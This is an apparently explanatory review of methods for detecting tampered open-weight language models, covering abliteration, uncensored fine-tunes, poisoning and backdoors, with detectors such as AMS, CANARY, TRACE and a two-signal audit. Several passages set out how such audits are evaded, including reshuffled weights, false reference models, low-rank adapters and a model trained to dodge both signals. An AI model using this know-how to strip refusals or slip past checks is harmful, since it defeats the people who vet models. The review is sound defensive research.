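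For each size of model, the researchers trained a poisoned version and a clean version with the same recipe and the same ordinary conversations. They also trained the poisoned version on copies of those conversations that contained the hidden upload. To measure how much a matrix had changed, they compared the distribution of its values with the original's. If 50% of the original's weights were below some value and 50.67% of the suspect's were, the gap at that value would be 0.0067. The largest such gap, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the matrix's drift, and the largest drift among the matrices is the model's score.

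| Model | Clean twin | Poisoned model | Ratio | Ratio after equal numbers of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The poisoned models had twice as much data as their clean twins and trained for twice as many steps. The last column therefore measures them halfway through training, after the same number of steps as the twins. They had still moved further from the original.

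Drift can't show whether a model was poisoned unless it is compared with a clean twin's, because the clean 8-billion-parameter model drifted about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one. But Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one clean twin of each size, so they don't know how much drift varies between clean runs. Lelle's experience with random starting points suggests that it could vary a lot. Pallakonda and colleagues propose flagging a model if it drifts more than 1.3 times as far as its clean twin, but this test would miss the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model when both twins had trained for the same number of steps. They could still flag it by its activations on ordinary prompts, which had shifted 1.20 times as much as the clean twin's.

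Only someone who knows the recipe can use this check. A hub could require uploaders to state their training data and settings, and could afford to train a clean twin for a popular model. But an attacker could misreport the recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how much mismatch the comparison tolerates.

### Harmless edits with the same pattern

False alarms occur mainly because many legitimate changes also have low rank. An ordinary rank-16 adapter has a rank-one energy fraction of at least 0.06, about 60 times that of a random change. The fraction is usually higher because the adapter's patterns differ in strength. When Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and tested it on others, using the fraction alone caught 72% of the tampered models and flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

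Edits that strengthen refusals are an even closer match. Instead of subtracting $r r^\top W$, a developer could add it:

$$W + r r^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The model now writes twice as strongly along the refusal direction. This change to the weights differs from abliteration's only in sign, and squaring removes the sign, so both edits have a fraction of exactly 1. None of Hurtado's harmless models had strengthened refusals, and he warns that the audit's false-positive rate would probably be higher if some had.

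The checker can find the missing information in the edited matrices by measuring how strongly each one writes along (1, 0), the strongest output direction in both differences. The original's row for this direction is (3, 1). Abliteration turns it into (0, 0), and the strengthening edit turns it into (6, 2). A row that has shrunk to nearly zero means that somebody erased whatever the direction carried. This test takes little compute, but strengthening refusals by training instead of a direct edit may not change the row so clearly. Somebody might also erase a direction that has nothing to do with refusals, so the checker has to run the original model on harmful and harmless prompts to find out what the direction carries.

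### Without a trusted original

A checker with only the suspect model can't subtract the original weights to find what changed. A merged weight of 0.31 could be an original 0.30 plus a change of 0.01, or 0.25 plus 0.06, and the file doesn't show which. The checker can still split the full matrices into patterns, but the strongest ones mostly reflect what the model learned in its original training.

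Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the five reinforcement-learning models, on which WeightWatch had been nearly perfect. Without subtraction, it still flagged every triggered prompt for two of them. By the end of the answer, it had flagged 43% and 45% for two others and 7%, no better than chance, for the fifth. It also now raised false alarms on about 10% of ordinary chats for all five models.

Even having the genuine original may not help if the attacker has rearranged the suspect model. The internal positions of a language model have no fixed order, so an attacker can shuffle them consistently in every matrix without changing any answer. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's then compares unrelated weights. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the checker would notice, because the difference would be enormous. But the checker would have to undo the shuffle before the patterns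 in the difference were meaningful again.

Abliteration may be an exception that can be detected without the original model. The edited matrix in the toy example has a row of zeros, which is visible without knowing the earlier values. In general, $r^\top W' = 0$, which means that no edited matrix can write along $r$. A checker could therefore search a suspect model for a direction along which none of its layers writes anything. A single matrix may have such an empty direction by chance, but the same one in every layer would be hard to explain without an edit. This method needs testing on real checkpoints, and it would work only for the simplest edits. Tools that weaken refusals by different amounts or along different directions in each layer would not leave a shared empty direction, and further training could make the layers write along one again.

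## Measuring how the model represents harmful requests

A checker can also measure a model's activations instead of inspecting its weights. If an intact model's activations differ strongly between harmful and harmless prompts, and tampering shrinks that difference or changes its direction, the checker can detect the tampering without a copy of the original weights. This approach also works on compressed copies, which a hash can't match to the original. When Messenger quantized Llama 3.1 8B to as few as four bits, the measurement shifted by at most 4.4%.

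Messenger works at Google Cloud, and Google released the scanner, AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), as free software in April 2026. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) presents it as a way to find out in 10 to 40 seconds whether a downloaded model is safe to run. The announcement gives scores for 14 model configurations but not how often those models answered harmful requests. Messenger's later paper includes those rates, and its conclusions are more cautious.

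### How AMS scores a model

AMS runs a model on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the questions are how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. AMS uses 16 pairs for each of three concepts. "Harmful content" covers dangerous questions like the one about explosives, "injection resistance" covers attempts to override the developer's instructions, and "refusal capability" covers orders such as writing malware. AMS records only the activation at the last token of each prompt and doesn't have the model write answers.

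For each concept, AMS calculates the difference between the two groups' average activations, as for the refusal direction, and scales it to length 1 to get a direction $\hat v$. The projection of an activation $h$ onto this direction, $\hat v^\top h$, is a single number that gives its position along the line between the two averages. AMS then calculates how far apart the two groups are on this line:

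$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(\sigma^+)^2 + (\sigma^-)^2}{2}}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts, and $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are their standard deviations. Suppose the harmful prompts average 9 with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmless ones average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The pooled standard deviation is about 1.58, so the separation is 6/1.58, or about 3.8.

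AMS tries the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5 on all three concepts. If the lowest of the three separations is between 2.0 and 3.5, AMS issues a warning, and if it is below 2.0, AMS rates the model critical. If the positions were normally distributed, a dividing line halfway between the averages would misclassify about 4% of prompts at a separation of 3.5 and 16% at 2.0.

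This check, which Messenger calls Tier 1, needs no reference model. Tier 2 compares the model with a stored baseline from a trusted copy. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions must be above 0.8, and the separation must differ from the baseline's by less than 20% (Messenger calls this difference drift). A baseline takes up about 50 kilobytes, so a publisher could easily distribute one with each model.

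AMS uses the same 32 prompts to find the direction and to measure the separation along it. Chance differences between the two groups influence the direction, which makes the groups look further apart than they would on new prompts. A checker could estimate the size of this effect by randomly swapping the labels within pairs and repeating the calculation.

### Results on 14 models

Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and gave each 20 harmful requests. A program classified the answers by searching their first 250 characters for refusal phrases, and partial compliance apparently counted as half. The table shows the separation on harmful content, its 95% confidence interval and the compliance rate.

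| Model | Type | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard chat model | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard chat model | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard chat model | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Standard chat model | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Standard chat model | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Standard chat model | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
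| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Standard chat model | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | Abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | Abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| DarkIdol (Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored fine-tune | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | Uncensored fine-tune | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
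| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw pretrained | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Raw pretrained | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |

All six models that scored below the pass threshold of 3.5 complied with at least 75% of the requests. But the abliterated Gemma model and DarkIdol passed despite complying with nearly every request, so AMS missed two of the five models modified to remove refusals.

Messenger had chosen the thresholds on these same models. To see how well they would work on a new model, he left out each model in turn, set the thresholds on the other 13 and classified the one left out. This gave the expected rating for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%. Only two of the four errors were models that wrongly passed, the abliterated Gemma model and DarkIdol. The abliterated Llama model was rated critical instead of receiving a warning. Mistral was also rated critical, which fits its behavior but counted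 as an error because its publisher labels it a standard chat model.

The scores are also very uncertain. Messenger resampled each set of 16 pairs 1,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated the separation each time to get an interval. Half of the intervals were wider than 3.4, which is about the same as the pass threshold. He recommends judging a model by the lower end of its interval. By that rule, only two of the seven standard chat models would pass, and Gemma 2 9B, which complied with 5% of the requests, would get a warning.

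The intervals may not be reliable either. Llama 3.2 3B's score is above its interval, which Messenger attributes to the upward bias from choosing the direction that best separates the sample. But the scores of both raw Llama models are below their intervals, which an upward bias can't explain.

Across the 14 models, those with larger separation tended to comply less (correlation −0.55, p = 0.043). Separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.42, and not statistically significant. Most of the relationship comes from the difference between models with very low scores and the rest. Among the six standard chat models that passed, the correlation was close to zero. Llama 3.2 3B had nearly twice the separation of Gemma 2 9B but complied six times as often.

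### Four kinds of modification

Messenger divides the modifications into four kinds by their effect on the activations.

The separation is low in Dolphin 2.9, at most 1.4 on harmful content at every layer Messenger tried. Its maker trained a raw Llama 3 model on examples from which refusals had been filtered out. Messenger explains that without safety training, a model never learns to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. That can't be true in general, because his appendix lists the raw version of Gemma 2 9B, which has had no safety training and passes on all three concepts, with a lowest score of 5.29. The raw Qwen2.5 7B gets a warning, at 2.75. A model can evidently learn from ordinary text to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without learning to refuse either.

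In the abliterated Llama 3.1, the separation falls from 5.67 to 3.33 and the direction changes. A toy example with two numbers per activation shows how both can happen. Suppose the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (3, 4). Erasing the first number leaves (0, 4), which is shorter and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original. In the abliterated Llama, the similarity was 0.55 at the selected layer and as low as 0.30 at another. Both tiers flag this model, which complied with 93% of the harmful requests. However, it still scores 5.96 on the concept called refusal capability, well above the pass threshold.

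In the abliterated Gemma 2, the direction turns only slightly, with an average similarity to the original of 0.84 across the layers, and the separation hardly changes. Gemma 2 rescales each layer's output before adding it to the running activations, and the uploader reported using a different edit because the usual one didn't work as well on this model. Scanning more layers doesn't help the stand-alone check, because the separation is nearly the same in the original and edited models at every layer. The lowest separation was 3.21 in the original and 3.12 in the edited model, both at layer 8.

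DarkIdol shows no visible change. Its separation of 5.45 is close to the 5.67 of the model it came from, stays above 4 at every layer tested, and lies along an intact direction. The first version of *AMS* (2026) reported that DarkIdol had "unexpectedly passed" and suggested that its uploader might have mislabelled an ordinary model as uncensored, but tests of its answers ruled that out. Only its maker seems to know how DarkIdol was trained. Messenger suggests that the training may have changed only the last layers, or how likely the model is to use the words of a refusal. PrisonBreak's bit flips also left the refusal direction nearly normal.

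### Does the baseline comparison catch the Gemma model?

Messenger's figures don't support his claim that Tier 2 detects the abliterated Gemma model. Under his rule, a model passes if its similarity is above 0.8 and its drift is below 20%. At layer 33, which he names as the best layer for Gemma, the similarity is 0.83 and the separation falls from 4.70 to 4.01, a drift of about 15%, so the model passes.

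At some of the middle layers, the similarity falls to 0.70, which would fail. Messenger writes that the model fails at most layers, although the average similarity is 0.84. The appendix also gives layer 22, not layer 33, as the selected layer for the original Gemma model. Whether Tier 2 catches the edit may therefore depend on which layer the tool compares. In the documentation of the released tool, Google's *AMS*, the threshold is lower, and a model passes with any similarity above 0.7. The abliterated Gemma model never falls below 0.70, so it would pass at nearly every layer.

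Raising the threshold would catch it, and some evidence suggests that 0.83 reflects a real change. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recalculated the refusal directions of three model families 64 times from random samples of the same prompts. The similarity stayed above 0.9 for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but for some versions of Qwen3 8B it was only 0.7–0.8 in the early and middle layers, so a single threshold for all models makes little sense. AMS uses fewer prompts, which adds noise, but it gives both models the same prompts, which should cancel some of that noise.

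A stricter threshold would also flag more ordinary fine-tunes. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on a mixture of reasoning problems and everyday conversations. The refusal direction drifted in all three, most sharply during the first pass through the data and strongly in the layers near the output. When they added a penalty that limited the drift, the models kept more of their refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore make a model less safe even when nobody intends to jailbreak it. A shifted refusal direction is a good reason to test the model's answers, but not to accuse the uploader. In Hurtado's later test on public models, Tier 2 caught fewer than half of the tampered ones.

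### CANARY: looking for harmful training in the activations

AMS tests whether a single contrast is still present. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) instead examines everything that fine-tuning changed in the activations and is meant to filter out the harmless part. Parekh designed it for a service where customers upload their own training data and someone might mix a few harmful examples into a large ordinary set.

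The checker runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10 to 30 prompts and subtracts one model's activations from the other's at a middle layer. The prompts should come from the same field as the fine-tuning, but nobody has to label them as harmful or harmless. Most of the difference may reflect a new writing style, so CANARY passes it through a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary by compressing and rebuilding many activations from the original model:

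$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ calculates a strength for every feature. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds up the patterns for the features that remain. The $b$ terms are constants learned in training. Because each activation uses only a few features, a feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a type of punctuation.

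CANARY applies the encoder to the difference between the two models, sets the features linked to style to zero, decodes the rest and measures its size:

$$S(x) = \left\lVert \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)))\big)\right\rVert^2$$

Suppose fine-tuning changed a formatting feature by 5 and two features about medicine by 2 and 1. If the three features' patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the full change has a squared size of 25 + 4 + 1 = 30. The score leaves out the formatting feature, so it is 4 + 1 = 5. To identify style features, Parekh exaggerated the difference between the two models and chose the features that this suppressed most. These features were active on most text and related to formatting, punctuation and tone.

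The checker averages the score over all the prompts and flags the model if the average is unusually high for a clean fine-tune. Each prompt takes only two runs, but the checker first needs a trusted original model, an autoencoder trained on it, and some fine-tunes known to be clean.

In the main test, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on medical advice, with harmful advice making up 1%, 2%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the examples. CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 at every level. With the threshold set two standard deviations above the average clean score, it detected all the contaminated models. Parekh puts the false-positive rate below 2.5%, but that figure follows from the threshold if clean scores are normally distributed, and wasn't measured by counting false alarms.

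Other fine-tunes support the claim that CANARY responds to harmful content. When Parekh replaced the harmful examples with ones in the voice of a legal adviser, or with random tokens, the AUROC was about 0.5, so these models looked like clean ones. But the signal barely grew with the number of harmful examples. The gap between clean and contaminated models was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful examples and 3.67 with 20%, although Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable amount assumes that the signal grows in proportion to their number. The signal may therefore partly reflect some other difference between the training runs.

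The evidence for larger models and other families is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports the 1% result "across four model architectures", but Parekh gives results only for 5% and 10% in the tests on other families. Three of the four models, including Qwen, had an AUROC of at least 0.95 at 5%, while SmolLM2-1.7B had about 0.82 because its clean fine-tunes varied much more. None of the four had more than about 2 billion parameters.

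Parekh also tried to hide the contamination. Rewriting the harmful advice in a clinical tone made no difference, and adding noise during training lowered the AUROC only to 0.95–0.98. Training a rank-4 LoRA adapter instead of the full model lowered it to 0.82–0.86. Parekh calls this self-defeating because a low-rank change also limits how much harm the attacker can add. But abliteration is a low-rank change that still jailbreaks a model, and public hubs host many LoRA adapters, so this weakness matters in practice.

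According to Parekh, CANARY detects contamination before it affects what the model writes. Models with less than 7.5% contamination gave no detectable harmful advice, even when he amplified their difference from the original model as they wrote. At 7.5% and 10% contamination, 13.3% of the answers were harmful, and at 15% and 20%, 26.7% were. These tests used 30 prompts, and finding no harmful answers among 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. In another experiment, a model with 5% contamination gave harmful answers 70% of the time before Parekh suppressed the features responsible. He presumably used different prompts there, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that contamination below 7.5% doesn't show in a model's answers.

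The autoencoder may not be essential for detection. When Parekh scored single prompts instead of whole models, CANARY had an AUROC of 0.96. Comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token also gave 0.96, and the unfiltered size of the change in activations gave 0.88. The autoencoder's main advantage is that it shows which features changed. Suppressing a few of those features cut harmful answers from 70% to 10% without making the text less fluent.

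CANARY could in principle detect a change like DarkIdol's, because it doesn't depend on the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. But Parekh tested it only on harmful medical advice, which is a different kind of behavior from a general loss of refusals.

### Why a model can represent harm and still comply

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for models like DarkIdol in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers of the chat template, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

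To test whether the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse ordinary harmless requests. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its representation of harmfulness.

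AMS probably measures something closer to harmfulness than to refusal. Messenger's example code gives the model a plain prompt without a chat template, so the last token is the end of the request. Measuring harmfulness would explain why the raw Gemma model passes and why the abliterated Llama does so well on "refusal capability". The choice of layer may also matter. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama 3.1 8B are most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. AMS selects layer 16 for this model, where the two directions may still be hard to tell apart. A scanner could measure refusal separately, after the template and in a late layer, but it is not known whether this would expose DarkIdol.

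Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, measured the same gap in three models that they had fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples each. After the fine-tuning, the models complied with 97–98% of a set of harmful requests about hacking. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to distinguish 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. In the late layers, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.97, about the same as before the fine-tuning.

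Tian and colleagues trained a new classifier for each model, so their result shows that the information was still there but doesn't establish whether it was in the same place. They also found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 54.4° on average (a cosine similarity of about 0.58). A check that measures only separation would probably pass such a model, while comparing the direction with a baseline could flag it. The scans are therefore most useful for detecting crude abliteration and models that never had safety training, and adding a baseline lets them also detect fine-tunes that turn the direction far enough.

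Refusals can also fail after the point where these scans measure the model. Tian and colleagues gave one of their fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 110 harmful requests and calculated how likely it was to begin each answer with a refusal. The probability was at least 90% for 32 requests, and for 22 of those, the model began by refusing and then supplied the harmful content.

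## Auditing public checkpoints with both signals

A checker with a model's weights and a trusted original can measure both the weight difference and the activations. In July 2026, Hurtado combined both measurements in an audit for platforms that want to check, before hosting a model, whether someone has removed its refusals. This audit is the closest so far to a field test because it scored models that other people had uploaded instead of models trained for the experiment.

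### The activation gap ratio

The audit starts by finding the refusal direction of the reference model. Hurtado used 500 harmful prompts from three standard test collections and paired each with a harmless one on a similar topic, beginning with the same verb. This gives a direction $r^{(l)}$, scaled to length 1, for each layer in the middle third of the model. The gap measures how far apart the harmful and harmless averages lie along these directions:

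$$\text{gap}(M)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{l\in B} \left(\mu^{(l)}(M)-\nu^{(l)}(M)\right)^{\top} r^{(l)}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\text{gap}(\text{suspect})}{\text{gap}(\text{reference})}$$

Here $B$ is the set of middle layers, and $\mu^{(l)}(M)$ and $\nu^{(l)}(M)$ are model $M$'s average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at layer $l$. The activation gap ratio $\rho$ is near 1 for an intact model and near 0 if the two averages no longer differ along the refusal direction.

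The toy model from the first section averaged (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so its gap is 2. If a suspect copy averages (1.4, 1) and (1, 1), its gap is 0.4 and the ratio is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

AMS calculates a new direction for every model it scans, so its separation score can stay high even when the direction has turned. The gap ratio falls in that case because it measures the suspect model along the reference model's direction. For example, if the difference between the averages keeps its length but turns until its cosine similarity to the original is 0.55, the ratio falls to 0.55. Dividing by the reference's gap makes the results comparable across model families, whose activations can differ greatly in size.

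Abliteration also makes activations smaller overall, which could lower the ratio by itself. To rule this out, Hurtado scaled all activations to length 1 and repeated the measurement on abliterated models from two families. The ratios rose only from 0.04–0.24 to 0.07–0.32.

### What each signal misses

The gap ratio responds specifically to refusals, but it can miss edits that remove them along several directions at once, as Heretic's edits do. It can also miss changes to reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. The audit measures at the last token of the prompt, but these models may decide whether to refuse later, while they write.

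In both cases the weight difference still has a dominant pattern, so the rank-one energy fraction stays high. It also stayed high in six Qwen models as ordinary full fine-tuning removed their refusals. But the energy fraction doesn't show what an edit did. Hurtado erased the refusal direction from one copy of a model and a perpendicular direction from another. The first copy gave unsafe answers to 75% of harmful prompts and had a gap ratio of about 0. The second still gave no unsafe answers and had a gap ratio of 0.99. The energy fraction flagged both. Hurtado counts the second flag as a success because the gap ratio had missed that edit, but it would be a false alarm for a platform looking for lost refusals.

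The combined score puts the two signals on a common scale and adds them:

$$s=\frac{\bar\rho-\rho}{\mathrm{SD}(\rho)}+\frac{E_1-\bar E_1}{\mathrm{SD}(E_1)}$$

A bar marks an average and SD a standard deviation, both taken over a set of calibration models. Suppose the gap ratio averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the energy fraction averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table shows the scores of three imaginary models.

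| Imaginary model | Gap ratio | Energy fraction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain abliteration | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 |
| Removal along several directions | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1 + 2 = 1.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1 − 1.2 = −2.2 |

A threshold of 0 would catch both tampered models, although the gap ratio can't distinguish the second from the ordinary fine-tune.

The two signals have a correlation of −0.41, and Hurtado cites the negative correlation as a sign that they complement each other. But tampering lowers the gap ratio and raises the energy fraction, so signals that detected exactly the same models would also be negatively correlated. Because the correlation is only moderate, each signal could catch models that the other misses, but checking whether they do requires the detection rates.

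### The models in the test

Hurtado listed 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek. Scoring a checkpoint meant downloading all its weights, generating answers and calculating both signals. Hurtado had time to score 71 of them on a single workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory.

Qwen3Guard, an automatic judge, rated 57 of the 71 models as uncensored based on their answers to harmful prompts, and these became the tampered group. Hurtado left out the other 14, which still refused. If some of those were failed attempts to remove refusals, the audit might well flag them, so a platform could get more false alarms than occurred in the test.

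A separate group of 37 benign models came from the same families. It contained 26 models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, nine merges of several models and two general instruction-tuned models.

### Results on known and unseen families

On these 94 models, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the gap ratio and 0.90 for the energy fraction. The improvement over the energy fraction was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.09, so it could be very small.

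The benefit is clearer on unseen families. Hurtado left out one family at a time, chose the threshold that maximized detection rate minus false-positive rate on the others, and applied it to the family left out. Brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

| Detector | AUROC, all models | Detection rate, unseen families | False-positive rate, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.95 (0.90–0.98) | 0.90 (0.81–0.96) | 0.11 (0.03–0.22) |
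| Activation gap ratio | 0.84 (0.75–0.92) | 0.83 (0.72–0.91) | 0.27 (0.14–0.43) |
| Rank-one energy fraction | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) | 0.72 (0.60–0.82) | 0.11 (0.03–0.22) |
| AMS with a baseline (Tier 2) | 0.66 (0.55–0.77) | 0.42 (0.30–0.56) | 0.20 (0.09–0.34) |
| AMS without a baseline (Tier 1) | not reported | 0.35 | 0.06 (0.00–0.14) |

At the same false-positive rate, the combined score caught 90% of the tampered models, while the energy fraction alone caught 72%. The combined score missed about six of the 57 tampered models and wrongly flagged four of the 37 untampered ones. The abstract reports only four misses, but that count uses a threshold chosen on the same models. Those four were ordinary abliterations, and Hurtado doesn't explain why the score missed them.

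The intervals are wide and may still be too narrow, because they were calculated as if the models were independent. Models made from the same original with the same tool probably have similar scores.

Hurtado attributes the gap ratio's advantage over AMS to its use of a reference. The AMS results give only weak support for this. Adding a baseline to AMS raised its detection rate from 35% to 42%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 6% to 20%. The gap ratio also uses 500 pairs of prompts, compared with 16 per concept in AMS, and averages over many layers, which may explain much of its advantage.

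It is also too early to say which kinds of harmless models cause the most false alarms. With the threshold chosen on all the models, the audit flagged two of the nine merges and three of the 26 fine-tunes. Hurtado concludes that false alarms concentrate in merges, but with one fewer flagged merge, the two rates would have been about the same.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose a hub receives 1,000 uploads and 50 of them have lost their refusals. At the rates for unseen families, the audit catches 45 of the 50 but also flags about 105 of the 950 clean models, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. A pass is more informative, because only about five of the 850 models that pass have been tampered with, which lowers the chance for a given model from 5% to 0.6%.

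These numbers depend heavily on the false-positive rate, which comes from a test on only 37 models. The confidence interval for that rate runs from 3% to 22%. The share of correct flags would be 61% at the low end and 18% at the high end.

A rate of 50 in 1,000 is plausible for some language models. 10a Labs reports 879 to 1,077 uncensored uploads a month on Hugging Face in early 2026. Somewhat under half of recent ones came from Chinese models, and Qwen accounts for about four fifths of that share, or very roughly 300 to 440 uncensored models a month. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 180–210 new Qwen-based repositories a day in total, or about 5,500 to 6,400 a month. On these figures, between 5% and 8% of new Qwen-based repositories would be uncensored.

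The share is much lower across the whole hub. The 12,360 repositories in 10a Labs' collection amount to about 0.6% of the more than 2 million public models that Hugging Face (2026) reported. Many of those models don't generate text. At that rate, only about one flag in 20 would be right.

These estimates leave out covert tampering, for which the audit would be most useful.

### Why the reference must be genuine

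Both signals measure the suspect against the reference, so a false reference can defeat both. If an uploader presents an already abliterated relative as the original, the weight difference no longer contains the full edit. The reference's own gap is also small, which pushes the ratio back towards 1. Hurtado tested this trick twice and got ratios of 0.69 and 0.73, high enough to pass. No threshold solves this, because a model compared with itself has a weight difference of zero and a ratio of exactly 1.

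An operator can use the tool described in *modelDNA* (Adil and Aamir, 2026) to identify a model's base from its weights instead of relying on the uploader's label. The tool samples weights from the same positions in two models' matrices and calculates their cosine similarity. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the similarity stays close to 1. Even a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also compares three other statistics, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads only 100–300 megabytes of the roughly 15-gigabyte file.

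Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models with documented origins. It picked the right parent from eight candidates each time and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons across families. However, they didn't test wrong candidates from the right family, such as an abliterated relative. Such a relative shares most of its weights with the original, so a close match doesn't show that the candidate is clean.

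An operator can still use the tool to find the right family, and then download the original from its publisher and verify the signature.

### Labels and missing cases

Because an automatic judge decided which models were uncensored, its mistakes could distort the results. Hurtado therefore ran the saved answers of 59 models through Granite Guardian, an automatic judge from another company. The two judges agreed on 55 models. Three of the other four had complied without writing anything that Granite Guardian classified as harmful.

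More importantly, every tampered model in the test was already identifiable from its answers, so the results don't show whether the audit can find one that behaves well when tested, such as a model with a backdoor.

The benign group also contained no quantized copies, which are common on public hubs, and no models with strengthened refusals. In a separate experiment by Hurtado, safety training raised an abliterated model's refusal rate from 12% to 100%, but its energy fraction was still 1.0. Checking whether the edit lies along the refusal direction didn't help, because strengthening refusals changes the same direction. The gap ratio might keep such a model below the threshold, but Hurtado reports no combined score for it.

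Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested a method called TRACE on this distinction. They fine-tuned copies of a trusted model on one of three things: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, or ordinary tasks. They then averaged the weight differences for each kind of training. Given a suspect model, TRACE looks for the mixture of harmful and non-harmful averages that best reproduces its weight difference:

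$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C+\gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the average for harmful compliance, $\mu_N$ is the average for the other two kinds combined, and neither amount $\gamma$ can be negative. If the best fit uses 3 parts of the harmful average and 1 part of the combined average, the score is 0.75. Unlike the energy fraction, this score depends on the sign of the changes.

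The most relevant test used pairs of models trained on the same prompts in the same order. One model in each pair learned to answer the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. TRACE had an average AUROC of 0.988 across four original models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.66 for CANARY and 0.57 for a method that Bao and colleagues adapted from WeightWatch. WeightWatch normally monitors a running model, and the 0.57 doesn't measure how well it does that.

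TRACE has not been tested on publicly uploaded models. Bao and colleagues trained all the test models themselves, most of them on about 100 examples, and included no abliterated ones. The method can also identify only the kinds of training represented among its reference models. Its AUROC on backdoored models was 0.23, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.72 when the researchers added backdoored models to the references. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough for good results, so an operator would have to train 12 to 24 models for each original model.

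The two-signal audit can also fail against a determined owner. Hurtado showed that someone with full access could train one small model to evade both signals.

### What to do with a flag

Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged checkpoints manually instead of rejecting them automatically, and reporting both signals along with the combined score. The reviewer should first confirm that the reference came from the publisher, since neither signal is very informative otherwise.

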